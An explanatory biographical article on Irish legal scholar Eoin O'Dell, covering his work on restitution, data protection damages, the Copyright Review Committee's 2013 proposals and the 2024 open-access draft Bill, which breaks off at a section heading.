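# Eoin O'Dell: Irish legal scholar, copyright reformer and author of the Cearta.ie blog

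## Academic career and work on restitution and compensation

Eoin O'Dell is an Irish legal scholar at Trinity College Dublin who writes on private law, freedom of expression and copyright. Outside the university, he is known mainly for his work on law reform. He chaired the Copyright Review Committee, which the Irish government set up in 2011, and served on the Legal Advisory Group on Defamation. He is also a principal investigator of SCOIR, a research project on open access to scholarship, and writes the law blog Cearta.ie. He matters to Irish law reform largely because he tends to supply replacement wording when he criticises a statute or Bill.

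O'Dell holds law degrees (BCLs) from the National University of Ireland and Oxford and a PhD from Cambridge, and he is a barrister. Trinity College Dublin elected him a Fellow in 2003, according to his staff page, *Dr. Eoin O'Dell*. Fellows are academics elected for their scholarship, and they are members of the corporation that legally constitutes the college. He has also been Chair of the Fellows. In early 2026 he was still an Associate Professor, a grade below full professor, though newspapers often call him "Professor".

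He was President of the Irish Association of Law Teachers in 1998–99 and edited the *Dublin University Law Journal* from 1999 to 2004, after eight years as its technical editor. The journal was behind schedule when he took over. An article he wrote for the volume dated 1998 was not published until 2000, as part of what he called a rescue operation.

The International Association of Privacy Professionals' profile *Eoin O'Dell* lists his lesser advisory posts. He belonged to a group that advised the European Commission on common principles of private law for a possible European Civil Code, and to Ireland's Statute Law Revision Committee. He also sat on the Government Data Forum, which advised ministers on problems arising from the digital economy. He was legal adviser to the Digital Repository of Ireland, an archive. Digital Rights Ireland's *Eoin O'Dell joins DRI* announced that he had joined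 the campaigning group's board.

Four fields recur in his work. Restitution law requires people to give back gains, especially those received at another's expense without legal justification. Defamation law protects people's reputations from damaging false statements. Freedom of expression is the right to speak, publish and receive information within legal limits. Copyright gives authors, and those who buy their rights, control over the copying and distribution of their works.

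### From report to Act

An expert report has no legal force in Ireland. Its proposals go no further unless a minister takes them up or a member of the Oireachtas (the Irish parliament) puts them into a private member's Bill. A minister who accepts a proposal usually begins with a general scheme, a set of "heads" describing what each section will do. An Oireachtas committee may take evidence on the scheme, and government lawyers then write the Bill. The Dáil (lower house) and the Seanad (upper house) each debate the Bill's principle, go through it section by section and vote on the amended text. The Bill becomes an Act when the President signs it, although many Acts take effect only when a minister makes a commencement order. A proposal can fail at any of these stages, and a change of minister or a general election is often enough to end it.

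The Constitution limits what the Oireachtas may enact. It protects freedom of expression, but also a person's good name and property, so a reform of defamation or copyright law has to respect interests on both sides. Judges can strike down an Act that conflicts with the Constitution, and the President can refer a Bill that may conflict with it to the Supreme Court before signing. EU law also limits the Oireachtas and prevails over Irish Acts. EU regulations apply directly, while directives oblige each member state to legislate for a stated result. Where the Irish wording is unclear, judges interpret it in the light of the directive. The 2001 Copyright Directive constrains copyright reform by limiting the exceptions (uses of a work without the owner's permission) that member states may adopt.

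### Restitution and unjust enrichment

O'Dell first specialised in restitution, whose foundations lawyers were still debating in the 1990s. Courts had long explained the duty to return a mistaken payment by pretending that the recipient had promised to return it. By the end of the decade, the highest courts of Ireland, England, Canada and Australia had replaced this fiction with unjust enrichment, the principle that a person must give up a gain made at another's expense if the law treats it as unjust. Under this principle, a court asks whether the defendant gained, whether the gain was at the claimant's expense, whether it was unjust (for instance, because the claimant paid by mistake), and whether the defendant has a defence.

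His article "Bricks and Stones and the Structure of the Law of Restitution" applied these enquiries to the Bricklayers' Hall case of 1996, in which Dublin's city authority sought to recover an overpayment to a trade union for its hall. O'Dell (2000) summarised the argument in *The cure for multi-causal restitution*, a message to an online group of restitution lawyers. He argued that the union's gain was unjust on two grounds, the authority's mistake and the failure of the basis on which it paid. The Supreme Court nevertheless dismissed the claim because an earlier decision had settled the matter. O'Dell thought the Court had misapplied that doctrine, though he accepted that public policy might justify the same result. He also resisted a suggestion in the High Court that the union held the money on trust. In his view, unjust enrichment creates only a personal duty to repay, and a claimant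 must show something more to be treated as owner of the money. The difference matters most when the recipient is insolvent, because an owner can take the property while a personal creditor ranks alongside the other creditors.

In the same message, O'Dell answered Peter Birks, the Oxford scholar who had done much to shape the subject. Birks had once thought that "restitution" and "unjust enrichment" covered exactly the same ground. He later changed his mind, because a person may also have to give something back because they agreed to or because they committed a wrong, and he proposed "unjust enrichment" as the name for the field. O'Dell replied that the meaning of this phrase was no more stable, since lawyers used it for anything from a precise legal test to a loose appeal to fairness. He preferred to fix both terms by convention, with unjust enrichment as the cause of action and restitution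 as its remedy. This gives courts a stable vocabulary, but it does not answer Birks's point that the word "restitution" naturally covers more.

Another dispute with Birks had more practical consequences. It concerned whether a wife who guarantees her husband's business debts under pressure from him, and then pays the bank, can recover the money. Birks and the restitution scholar Kit Barker made her claim depend on whether the bank had notice of the pressure. O'Dell's *Restitution, Coercion by a Third Party, and the Proper Role of Notice* (1997) argued that this was an error, because the claim rests only on the pressure, which spoiled her consent. Notice matters only to the defence, where a recipient can show that it gave value in good faith and without notice. An innocent bank that lent to the husband therefore keeps the money on either view, but an innocent recipient who gave nothing in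 exchange would keep it on Birks and Barker's view and not on O'Dell's. O'Dell could also point out that Birks himself had argued, in another context, that notice belonged to the defence.

The leading English authority, *Barclays Bank v O'Brien*, seemed to conflict with O'Dell's argument. In that decision of the early 1990s, the House of Lords made notice decisive where a wife had given a bank security under her husband's influence. O'Dell (1997) replied in *Barclays*, another message to the group, that *O'Brien* was a contract case. It determined whether the bank could enforce its agreement with the wife, and no wife in the cases that followed it had sued to get money back. He argued that a court should first ask whether the contract is valid, and should apply a separate test to decide whether anyone must make restitution only if it is not.

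Steve Hedley, then at Cambridge and later O'Dell's colleague on the Copyright Review Committee, replied within hours. In *Barclays* (Hedley 1997), he agreed about *O'Brien* but asked why the consequences of unravelling a contract were not also part of contract law. This is a serious objection to the boundary O'Dell drew, if not to his result, because he had shown that the two questions are distinct, and that does not by itself prove that they belong to different branches of law.

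In 2000 he took up two older puzzles. His book chapter "The Case that Fell to Earth" concerned *Sinclair v Brougham* (1914), which arose from the collapse of a building society that had run a bank beyond its legal powers. *Banks, Swaps, Restitution and Equity*, a journal note on later litigation, recounts that the House of Lords rejected the depositors' ordinary claims for repayment but let them share the surviving assets with the shareholders. The decision was so controversial that in *Westdeutsche Landesbank Girozentrale v. Islington London Borough Council* (1996) the House of Lords invited argument on whether to abandon it, then abandoned it. O'Dell's long article "Tracing" dealt with the technique behind the 1914 result, by which a claimant follows value from one asset into another. In Whayman's example, if someone buys a vase with £50 of their own money and £50 of another person's, the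 other person's claim attaches to half the vase.

### The overpaid office-holder

In 2025 the Irish state discovered that its payroll office had taken the wrong pension deductions from ministers' pay. In *NSSO Statement by Minister Chambers*, Chambers, the minister responsible, said the errors were administrative and promised to recover what ministers owed and refund what the state owed them. O'Dell, on his blog *Cearta.ie*, called the matter a "straightforward case of the recovery of mistaken payments".

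An invented example that ignores tax shows why, and where complications could arise. A payroll office should deduct €500 a month from a minister's salary, but by mistake it deducts €300 a month for 30 months.

| Step | Invented figures |
|---|---|
| Overpayment | 30 × €200 = €6,000 |
| Extra spending she undertook only because of the overpayment | €2,500 |
| Sum due if change of position succeeds | €3,500 |

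The minister has gained €6,000 at the state's expense, and the gain is unjust because the state paid it by mistake. The payroll office's carelessness does not normally defeat the state's claim. Her best defence is change of position, which applies if she has lost some or all of the gain by relying on it in good faith. If she gave a charity €2,500 that she would otherwise have kept, her liability falls to €3,500. Groceries and mortgage payments do not reduce it, since she would have paid for those anyway. The defence fails if she knew about the error when she spent the money.

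This version of the defence depends only on how much of the gain is left. O'Dell saw the possibility of a broader Irish version in the Bricklayers' Hall judgments, in which a judge asks whether repayment would be just, but he regarded the narrower one as more principled. Estoppel is an older defence. legalguide.ie's *Limits to Recovery* lists its conditions as that the payer led the recipient to believe that the money was theirs, the recipient relied on this in good faith, and the recipient was not mainly to blame for the payment. A minister might argue that her payslips met the first condition.

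The Constitution is unlikely to help someone keep money that was wrongly paid to them. In *No constitutional right to retain money wrongly paid*, O'Dell (2001) reported a Supreme Court ruling that a man had to return Ir£43,000 in disability benefit. The judge could find no constitutional right to keep it.

The state's claim can thus fairly be called "straightforward", though a particular minister might still be able to prove a defence. The payroll office put the total owed at €359,829. By 10 February 2026, ministers had repaid or agreed to repay 72% of it, according to the Irish Examiner's *Former ministers owe over €100k between them for incorrect pension deductions*. Every serving minister had entered a repayment plan by then, and former ministers owed the remaining €100,752.

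Irish courts now use unjust enrichment in much harder cases. In *Bank of Ireland Mortgage Bank v Murray*, a fisherman's wife had taken out home loans of €40,000 and €200,000 without his knowledge. The High Court accepted that he had signed nothing, but held that he had benefited because the money went into the couple's joint account. It ordered him to pay €132,355 in restitution, The Irish Times reported in *Bank of Ireland failure to disclose loan sale in repossession case* (2025). The Supreme Court upheld restitution in 2026 even though statute barred similar relief in contract, according to the lawyers Chambers and Curran in *Irish Supreme Court upholds restitution and rejects locus standi in civil claims* (2026). That fits O'Dell's 1997 view that the failure of a contract and the duty to give back a benefit are separate questions.

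### Damages for data protection breaches

Compensation is measured by the claimant's loss, and restitution by the defendant's gain. O'Dell's main disagreement with the Irish courts over compensation began with a case involving a stolen van.

Michael Collins, a painter and decorator, claimed on his insurance with FBD in 2008. FBD's claims managers recommended settlement, but the company hired a private investigator, who improperly obtained a record of a past conviction. The Data Protection Commissioner found several breaches of the Data Protection Acts, and the Circuit Court awarded Collins €15,000. Feeney (2013) set the award aside on appeal in *Collins -v- FBD Insurance Plc*. Section 7 of the 1988 Act says only that those who handle personal data owe a "duty of care" under the law of torts, the law of civil wrongs. Feeney reasoned that breaching such a duty leads to damages only if the claimant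 proves damage, and that distress does not count unless it amounts to something like a recognised psychiatric injury. The EU directive behind the Act required compensation for "damage", and he read it as requiring nothing more. FBD still had to pay Collins's High Court costs, as TheJournal.ie's *Insurer ordered to pay costs in data breach case* reported.

O'Dell (2019), in *Damages for data protection breaches 1*, illustrated the rule with a hypothetical woman who charges her phone from a friend's laptop in 2017, and the friend secretly copies her intimate photographs. Under *Collins* she could not recover damages for her distress. O'Dell made two arguments against this. First, he argued that Feeney had confused two questions: whether a claim exists, which is where strict liability (liability without fault) matters, and what the claimant can then recover, which is where distress matters.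 Irish courts already treat distress as part of ordinary compensation. Second, he relied on EU law. The EU Court of Justice had held in *Leitner*, a package-holiday case, that "damage" includes non-material harm. The English Court of Appeal followed that ruling in *Google v Vidal-Hall* (2015) when it held that claimants could seek damages for distress alone under the same data protection directive. The English judges considered *Collins* but, as O'Dell (2015) recorded in *Full breach damages in data protection cases*, were "unable to place much weight on it".

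The EU argument is the better of the two. Feeney answered the first by citing Irish authority that negligence, the tort that section 7 most resembles, does not compensate mere upset. It is also not clear that Collins himself should have won. His lawyers argued that he did not have to prove any loss, and he proved none.

The Supreme Court approved *Collins* in *Murphy v Callinan* (2018), another case in which the claimant had shown no loss. In *Damages for data protection breaches 2*, O'Dell (2019) complained that the Court had discussed neither *Vidal-Hall* nor the EU case law. He cited in support a new English decision, *Lloyd v Google*, which allowed damages for loss of control over data even without distress. The UK Supreme Court reversed *Lloyd* in 2021 and required proof of financial loss or distress.

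By then the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) had replaced the directive. Its Article 82 grants compensation for "material or non-material damage". O'Dell (2017), in *Compensation for Breach of the General Data Protection Regulation*, compared the article across the EU's official languages and found at least five versions unnecessarily ambiguous. He expected the Court of Justice to read it broadly eventually, but advised member states to write an express claim for compensation into national law without waiting. The Irish government's general scheme did not fully do this, and he proposed amendments. The scheme assumed that one private party could rely on Article 82 directly against another, which he thought uncertain, according to Irish Legal News' *Expert calls for compensation clarification in Data Protection Bill*. He also warned that the gap could expose the state to claims, as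 reported in The Irish Times' *Trinity law professor warns on Data Protection Bill* (2017). Section 117 of the Data Protection Act 2018 did include the express right of action he had asked for, though his paper may not have been the reason.

His forecast about the Court of Justice has held up well. In *Österreichische Post* (2023), an Austrian sought damages because the postal service had inferred his political leanings. The Court rejected any minimum threshold of seriousness for non-material harm, but held that a claimant must prove damage and a causal link as well as a breach. The GDPR therefore does not allow the exclusion of distress in *Collins*, but it still requires proof of damage, as *Collins* did. In *Agentsia po vpisvaniyata* (2024), the Court went further and accepted that even a brief loss of control over data can be damage if the claimant shows that they actually suffered it.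 That ruling is closer than the UK Supreme Court's to the argument O'Dell had borrowed from *Lloyd*.

He also hoped that private claims would discourage breaches, but the evidence for this is weaker. The Court of Justice treats Article 82 as compensation, not punishment, which keeps awards low. In *Kaminski v Ballymaguire Foods* (2023), the Irish Circuit Court awarded €2,000 to a worker whose managers had shown colleagues a surveillance clip of him. In *Civil Remedies in Irish and EU Data Protection Law*, Adamson (2022) identified proof of damage as a separate obstacle for claimants. The Supreme Court has since removed a procedural obstacle by holding, in *Dillon v Irish Life* (2025), that a person suing for distress and anxiety over a data breach does not first need authorisation from the state's Injuries Resolution Board (Corrigan and Reilly, *Supreme Court settles key question about data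 breach claims*).

*Collins* and *Murphy* still apply to a narrow range of claims. The 1988 Act governed breaches before 25 May 2018, but by O'Dell's calculation the time limit for starting those claims expired in May 2024. The Act also still covers data processing for state security, defence and international relations, and some uses of the national DNA database. He expected such cases to be few but serious.

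## The Copyright Review Committee and its proposals

On 9 May 2011, Richard Bruton, Ireland's Minister for Jobs, Enterprise and Innovation, set up the Copyright Review Committee with O'Dell as its chair. The other members were Patricia McGovern, a Dublin solicitor, and Steve Hedley, a professor at University College Cork who had been O'Dell's opponent in the 1997 exchange about restitution. At the launch recorded in Trinity College Dublin's *Copyright Review Committee Headed by Trinity Academic Publishes Report* (2013), Bruton said he hoped for growth and jobs in the digital industry.

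The committee had to identify parts of Irish copyright law that people saw as barriers to innovation, and recommend changes to national law that would remove them. It also had to consider whether "US style" fair use, an open-ended exception under which a court weighs several factors, would suit Ireland, and propose amendments to any EU directives that prevented a necessary change.

The Copyright Review Committee held a public meeting on 4 July 2011 and received over 100 written submissions. It published a consultation paper on 29 February 2012, held a second meeting on 24 March and received about 180 more submissions. *Modernising Copyright*, the committee's report, is dated 1 October 2013 but was published on 29 October. It includes a draft Bill of 30 sections and makes more than 60 recommendations, as the minister told the Oireachtas in 2013. The cover shows the Cathach, a psalter that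 St Columba, by tradition, copied from one belonging to St Finian. A king ruled in Finian's favour with the words "to every book, its copy".

### The case for reform

The Copyright and Related Rights Act 2000 gives owners broad rights and then lists exceptions. A use outside the list can infringe copyright even if the owner loses nothing. New technologies often involve copying that nobody foresaw when the list was written, and the committee gave cloud computing and 3D printing as examples of technologies whose direction no legislature could predict. Its best argument was that a flexible exception would let judges deal with such cases as they arose, as American courts had done for photocopiers, video recorders and online search. Critics objected that only people who could afford to litigate would benefit, but the committee answered that everyone can rely on a precedent once a court has set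 it.

It also argued that people who buy music expect to play it on all their devices, and that a law forbidding this loses respect. Ireland had never fully adopted the exceptions EU law allowed for private copying, parody and much else, while Britain, Canada and Australia were moving ahead.

Many rightsowners rejected the premise that copyright was a barrier to innovation. The committee agreed that protection gives authors a reason to create, but did not accept that innovation comes only from protection. In return for wider exceptions, its draft Bill offered owners protection for the metadata that identifies a photographer's work. The Bill also let courts award restitutionary damages, which take away an infringer's gain; two of the committee's three members were restitution scholars.

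The committee admitted that it had received many anecdotes about fair use but little evidence that could settle the matter, and it recommended the exception "not without misgivings". Both the weak evidence and the misgivings gave the government an easy reason to refuse.

Bruton's department expected to finish its analysis in early 2014, but the government did not decide which proposals to pursue until July 2016. The Department of Business, Enterprise and Innovation gave the reasons for these choices in its *Regulatory Impact Analysis* (2018), which accompanied a government Bill. The President signed the resulting Act on 26 June 2019 (Austin, 2019), and most of it took effect on 2 December, according to Ireland's notification to the World Trade Organization.

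### A council and specialist courts

Section 3 of the draft Bill provided for a Copyright Council of Ireland. Authors, publishers, libraries, technology companies and users would set up a company with a 13-member board and fund it mainly through subscriptions. The minister could then recognise it by order, with the approval of both Houses. It would educate the public, write codes of practice and advise on policy, and it could run a licensing exchange and a voluntary service for settling disputes. Regulation would stay with the existing state office.

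Some submissions doubted that such a mixed body could agree on anything and wanted a council of rightsowners instead. The committee replied that this would be just another lobby group. The department also doubted that the members could agree, and feared that richer ones would dominate. It objected too to the cost of a new public body while the government was cutting the number of such bodies. The objection about cost fits the draft Bill poorly, since the council was to be a company that its members founded and largely funded. The doubt about agreement was harder to answer, and the council did not go ahead.

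The committee's proposals for the courts were more successful, though in a reduced form. A photographer whose work a company used without permission might have a claim worth €10,000, but an action in the High Court, then the usual place for such claims, could cost more than that. Section 4 would have let the photographer use the District Court's small claims procedure, which does not require a solicitor, for claims up to €15,000. A specialist court within the Circuit Court would have heard claims up to €75,000.

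The department answered that Irish courts heard too few intellectual property disputes to justify a specialist court. The small number of cases is weak evidence of low demand, because the department accepted that small claims were uneconomic in the High Court. It objected more convincingly to the small claims proposal, on the grounds that the clerks who run that procedure have no training in intellectual property and that other claimants could use it only for claims up to €2,000. The Copyright and Other Intellectual Property Law Provisions Act 2019 therefore gave the ordinary District and Circuit Courts power to hear infringement claims within their usual limits. The photographer can now avoid the High Court, but has no special court or simplified procedure.

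### How the fair use test would have worked

Irish law already allows fair dealing, meaning fair use of a work for a purpose listed in the statute, such as research, criticism or news reporting. The use must not unreasonably prejudice the owner's interests. A use for any other purpose does not qualify, however fair it is. In the United States any purpose can qualify, and the courts weigh four main factors: the purpose and character of the use, the nature of the work, the amount taken and the effect on the market.

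Section 29 of the draft Bill combined the two approaches. A court would first have to consider whether an existing exception covered the use. It would turn to fair use only if none did, and could then reason by analogy from the existing exceptions, which the Bill treated as examples of fair use. It could weigh up to eight listed factors and any others it thought relevant. The committee listed the factors that tend to favour the user first, then two general ones, then those that tend to count against the user.

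Suppose a company scans 5,000 out-of-print school textbooks. It sells a search tool that gives the title and page where a term appears but never displays the text. Assume that no existing exception applies.

| Factor in section 29 | In the invented case |
|---|---|
| Similarity to existing exceptions | Resembles content-mining, which helps the company |
| Purpose and character of the use | Commercial, but nobody reads the books through the tool |
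| Nature of the work | Factual books that the public benefits from finding |
| Amount used | Every page, which counts against the company |
| Effect on normal exploitation | Small, since the books are no longer on sale |
| Availability of the work or a licence | Counts against the company if it could have bought a licence at an ordinary price |
| Unreasonable prejudice to the owner | Little sign of any |
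| Acknowledgement | Each result names the book and its author |

The factors have no fixed weights. A court could well find this use fair, though that would be much less certain if an affordable licence were available. An American judge reached a similar result in November 2013, weeks after the committee reported, by holding that Google's scanning of books for search was fair use. An appeal court agreed in 2015.

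Under the first factor, a use that narrowly misses an existing exception will score well because it closely resembles that exception, even if the Oireachtas set the limit on purpose.

The department objected that fair use would make the law uncertain and increase litigation, without any proven economic benefit. It preferred specific exceptions. The committee had tried to reduce the uncertainty by arranging the factors and letting the minister prescribe fair uses in advance, but judges would still have had to balance eight considerations without Irish precedents. Like many of the critics the committee had answered in 2013, the department described the proposal as similar to the American doctrine and did not discuss the rule that existing exceptions come first.

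### Whether EU law left room

The department was sure that someone would challenge a fair use exception in court. The music industry had recently challenged Britain's 2014 exception for private copying, and the High Court in London quashed it in 2015 because the government had too little evidence that the exception would not harm rightsowners. The department therefore dropped the committee's very similar private copying proposals.

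Fair use faced a more basic difficulty because it is not among the exceptions permitted by the 2001 Copyright Directive, which harmonises the main rights in a work, including the rights to copy it and communicate it to the public. The committee argued that the directive did not harmonise the adaptation right, which covers reworked versions such as translations, so states could still make exceptions to it. It added that European courts were increasingly requiring a balance between copyright and other fundamental rights, such as freedom of expression. The committee complained that its critics simply asserted that EU law ruled out fair use, without addressing this reasoning.

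The complaint was fair, but the reasoning does not justify the proposal. Section 29 applied to all the owner's rights, including ordinary copying, so the point about adaptation could support only part of the proposal. The EU Court of Justice rejected the other argument in *Funke Medien* in July 2019, a month after the Irish Act was signed. It held that freedom of information and of the press cannot justify exceptions beyond the directive's list.

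A companion case, *Pelham*, undermined the innovation exception in section 21. This section allowed a lawful user to turn one work into another if the result was original and either substantially different from the first or a substantial transformation of it. The new work could not conflict with the normal exploitation of the first or unreasonably prejudice its owner. These conditions came from the three-step test in the Berne Convention, the main international copyright treaty. The user normally had to acknowledge the first work and tell its owner about the new one. The owner could defeat the exception by showing, with clear and convincing evidence, that they had begun a similar work within a reasonable time of first publication.

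*Pelham* concerned a two-second sample from a Kraftwerk recording. German law had long allowed people to publish an independent work created through the "free use" of an earlier one, but the Court held that a state could not keep such an exception outside the list. The German rule resembled section 21. The Irish government had already left the innovation exception out of its Bill because it saw no proof of tangible benefits.

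There was also a case for leaving the whole subject to the EU, because online services cross borders and a national exception gives little security to a company that operates in 27 countries. The committee accepted this for the liability of search engines and cloud services, where it advised waiting for the European Commission. But it wanted Ireland to lead on fair use, partly to gain a competitive advantage. That was reasonable for a country trying to attract technology companies, but Ireland turned out not to have the freedom to legislate that this required.

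### Links and snippets

Section 14 dealt with services that list links to other people's articles. A link would not infringe copyright unless the person providing it knew, or ought to have known, that it led to an infringing copy. Even then, the link would be lawful if it served the public interest. The service could also reproduce a "very small snippet" of the work beside the link. The committee took this phrase from a 2013 German law that did not define it, and supplied two alternative definitions. An extract would qualify if it had no more than 160 characters or no more than 2.5% of the words in the work, with a limit of 40 words in either case.

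The figures below assume six characters a word, including the space.

| Length of article | 2.5% of its words | Words in 160 characters | Longest extract that qualifies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 words | 10 | about 27 | about 27 words |
| 1,000 words | 25 | about 27 | about 27 words |
| 2,000 words | 50, cut to 40 by the cap | about 27 | 40 words |

The percentage test therefore helps only with longer articles, and above 1,600 words the cap stops the allowance from growing. An extract over the limit would not automatically be unlawful, since the draft left other cases to be judged on their facts. A qualifying snippet was still not allowed to harm the normal exploitation of the work.

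News was the committee's main example. Newspapers had reason to worry about their advertising income, because a reader who gets the gist of a story from a list of links may never visit the newspaper's page. The committee replied that publishers could still charge for anything longer than a snippet, and that 15 to 25 words was about what aggregators already displayed. This would not have reassured publishers who hoped to charge for the snippets themselves.

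The legal basis was also weak, because the committee again relied on the adaptation right, and repeating someone's sentence word for word is copying rather than adaptation. The Court of Justice had held in *Infopaq* (2009) that even an 11-word extract can infringe if it expresses the author's own creativity.

The department did not discuss the snippet rule in its 2018 analysis, and the rule never became law. An EU directive of April 2019 gave press publishers a new right against online services. It exempts links and "very short extracts" but, unlike the committee's rule, sets no word limit.

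### Content-mining

The committee was more successful with text and data mining, the automated analysis of large bodies of works, which it called content-mining. A researcher might search millions of social media posts for mentions of influenza to follow an outbreak. Copyright does not protect the facts the researcher finds, but the software usually has to copy the posts to find them, and that copying may infringe.

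Section 27 made content-mining a form of fair dealing for education, research or private study. It applied only to works that the researcher already had a right to use or that were freely available online, so it did not give free access to subscription journals. The researcher could bypass technical locks and quote what was needed to explain the results, but had to delete the copies afterwards. An approved licensing scheme could displace the exception for education.

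The government adopted the idea and much of the definition. When the minister presented the Bill to the Oireachtas, the account of its purpose repeated the committee's phrase "new facts, relationships, patterns, trends or anomalies". However, section 14 of the 2019 Act covers only non-commercial research, a limit that the committee's own section did not include. The narrower version was easier to defend because the 2001 Copyright Directive allows an exception for scientific research only to the extent justified by the research's non-commercial purpose. The department pointed out that companies could still benefit from published results, but they could not rely on the exception for their own commercial mining.

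### Digital deposit

Irish publishers must give copies of printed books to certain libraries, which preserve them for later generations. Section 26 would have extended this system, known as legal deposit, to digital publications, including websites. Automatic delivery would have overwhelmed the libraries, so the committee let them choose what to claim. A publisher would have had a month to send the work or let the library download it, and could have been fined up to €1,000 for refusing.

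The section also let the libraries copy anything available in Ireland through the internet. If a page had been open to everyone, a library could put its copy online even after the original disappeared. The power covered Irish domain names and work created or published in Ireland, so it would have covered an Irish newspaper with a ".com" address. Libraries would normally have been protected from defamation claims over what they archived.

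The department rejected "mandatory" digital deposit because of the cost of archiving systems, and proposed a voluntary scheme. Under the 2019 Act, libraries choose whether to ask for a digital copy of an individual publication and publishers must comply, which is broadly how the committee's scheme worked. The main difference is that the Act omits the power to archive the web.

In the July 2018 Oireachtas debate, a member proposed that the government at least study the matter. Section 108 of the 2019 Act accordingly required a report within twelve months on a web archive for the ".ie" domain. The deadline passed in June 2020. According to an Oireachtas record from February 2021, the National Library was still archiving only selected websites, as it had since 2011.

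In April 2024 Senator Fintan Warfield introduced the Copyright and Related Rights (Amendment) (Web Archive) Bill 2024 to have the National Library capture the whole ".ie" domain. His party, Sinn Féin (2024), quoted the library's estimate that half of all web records disappear every year. That May, the Oireachtas listed no stage for the Bill beyond its introduction. A general election followed in November, and unfinished Bills lapse at an election unless the new Houses restore them.

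## Open access to research, and copyright and AI

A decade after *Modernising Copyright*, O'Dell went back to drafting copyright legislation, this time for academics who cannot lawfully share their own articles. An academic typically writes an article on a public salary or grant, and other academics review it, usually without pay. The publisher then offers a contract that transfers the copyright or forbids the author to post the article elsewhere. Few authors refuse, because their careers depend on publication. Readers without a subscription must then pay for work that taxpayers have already funded. COMMUNIA's *Portuguese civil society proposes secondary publication rights and obligation* (2026) raises concerns about both the way institutions evaluate researchers and publishers' common practice of demanding copyright transfers they do not need.

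Irish libraries can pay to solve part of the problem. *How Ireland Is Crafting Its Own Path in Open Access* (Sharma, 2026) describes an agreement with the publisher Elsevier for 2026 to 2028. The agreement lets authors at participating institutions publish openly without paying a fee themselves, but covers only 1,450 articles a year.

There are two legal remedies. A secondary publishing right, which only a legislature can create, lets someone make research openly available even though a publisher has published it. Under rights retention, authors use contracts and university policies to keep enough rights to share their work, often by licensing it to their university before they sign with a publisher.

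Project SCOIR takes its name from the Irish word for "unharness", which also stands for secondary rights, copyright, open access, institutional policies and rights retention. Its goal, according to Project SCOIR, was open access to all publicly funded research publications. Trinity College Dublin and Technological University Dublin led the project jointly, and O'Dell led the work on legislation and rights retention, according to the project's work plan. The National Open Research Forum, which coordinates Irish policy on open research, approved the funding in October 2023, and the project was to run until November 2025. In *Vindicating Open Access to Research Outputs*, O'Dell (2024) also thanked Knowledge Rights 21, which campaigns for secondary publishing rights, for funding.

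### The 2024 draft Bill

Burbidge (2024) announced a first draft for the forum in August 2024. The October version, the Copyright and Related Rights (Research Outputs and Open Access) Bill 2024, appears with explanatory notes in Project SCOIR's *Vindicating Research Outputs* (2024). The Bill has seven sections, of which section 4 is the main one.

If public money paid for any part of the research, the author's employer must make the output available through an open repository, an online archive that is free for depositors and readers. The author or the funder may also deposit it, which fulfils the employer's duty. If the authors work for different universities, one university's deposit is enough for all of them. Without public funding, there is a right to deposit but no duty to do so.

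None of this would infringe copyright, and any contract term prohibiting or restricting it would be void. The repository copy must credit the author and the place of first publication, and must carry an open licence. The default is a Creative Commons licence (CC BY) that allows anyone to reuse the work, even commercially, if they credit the author. A narrower licence is possible where CC BY would be inappropriate.

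Section 4 does not apply to trade secrets, material that must stay confidential until a patent application is made, or work that another law bars from publication. It also excludes work in which a third party holds intellectual property rights, unless those rights derive from the publicly funded research. The draft lists the employer, a colleague, a co-author and the funder as examples of third parties whose rights would not prevent a deposit.

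The drafters chose a duty on employers because they thought that a new right within copyright would "unravel existing carefully calibrated copyright balances". Under the Copyright and Related Rights Act 2000, an employee is the author of work produced in the course of employment, but the employer is its first owner unless they agree otherwise. A university and a professor may therefore disagree about who owns an article. They would not need to settle this under the draft, because the university must deposit the article, and the professor may do so, whoever owns it. A duty also gives the university a reason to make deposit routine, whereas a right helps only if a busy researcher remembers to use it.

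Enforcement is the weaker part of the scheme. If a public employer fails to deposit an output and nobody else has deposited it, an employee who suffers as a result could complain to the Ombudsman, who investigates public bodies. The Ombudsman could also investigate without a complaint, but can only make recommendations. The draft sets no deadline for deposit, so it would be hard to say when a university had failed. A private company with a public grant would owe the same duty but fall outside the Ombudsman's remit. Section 6 would probably have more effect, because it lets Research Ireland, the state research funder, consider compliance when it awards grants.

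### One article, from acceptance to repository

Suppose two researchers at different Irish universities study oysters with a public grant. A journal accepts their article after peer review. The publisher's contract transfers the copyright and forbids them to post any version for twelve months.

| Version of the article | What it contains | Could the repository share it under the draft? |
|---|---|---|
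| Submitted manuscript | The authors' text before peer review | Yes, but it lacks the later corrections |
| Accepted manuscript | The authors' text after they have answered the reviewers | Yes, without a waiting period |
| Published version | The same text with the publisher's editing and layout | Only if the publisher licenses it |

At present, the biologist would break the contract by posting the accepted manuscript. Under the draft, the twelve-month ban would be void, and the biologist's university would upload the accepted manuscript with a reference to the journal. The colleague's university would not need to do anything more.

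The drafters' notes explain the scheme that way, but the wording of the third-party exception is less certain. Copyright protects the text of an article, not a particular file, so a publisher that has acquired the copyright also owns it in the accepted manuscript. On a strict reading, the publisher is a third party with rights in the work, and the exception would exclude the articles the Bill is meant to free. The better reading is that the publisher's rights in the text derive from the publicly funded research and so do not prevent a deposit, while its separate copyright in the page layout does not derive from the research and protects the published version. Adding publishers to the draft's examples, which currently omit them, would remove the doubt. The exception might also take a whole article outside the duty if it included one photograph licensed from a museum.

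The Netherlands has a more cautious rule, known as the Taverne Amendment. As Sharma explains, it allows short scientific works funded at least partly by Dutch public money to be shared openly after a "reasonable period". Dutch universities generally treat six months as reasonable. The biologist could therefore share the article in the Netherlands too, but only after the publisher had some months to sell it exclusively. Dutch law also leaves the choice to the author, while the Irish draft obliges the employer to act.

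The limit to short works matters more than the delay. The Irish draft covers research outputs of any length, so a university might have to put a scholar's 400-page book online as soon as the publisher accepted it. Books sell over years and often have small print runs, so a publisher could reasonably refuse one on those terms. The minister could narrow the definition of an output by regulation, but only in a way consistent with section 4.

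The draft also leaves "publicly funded" undefined, as do the Irish regulations on open data. It is therefore unclear whether the duty would apply to a historian who has a university salary but no research grant. EIFL, an organisation that works with libraries, expressly counts salaries as public funding in its 2025 model copyright law, because researchers in fields such as history and law seldom have grants.

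### Whether the copyright balance stays the same

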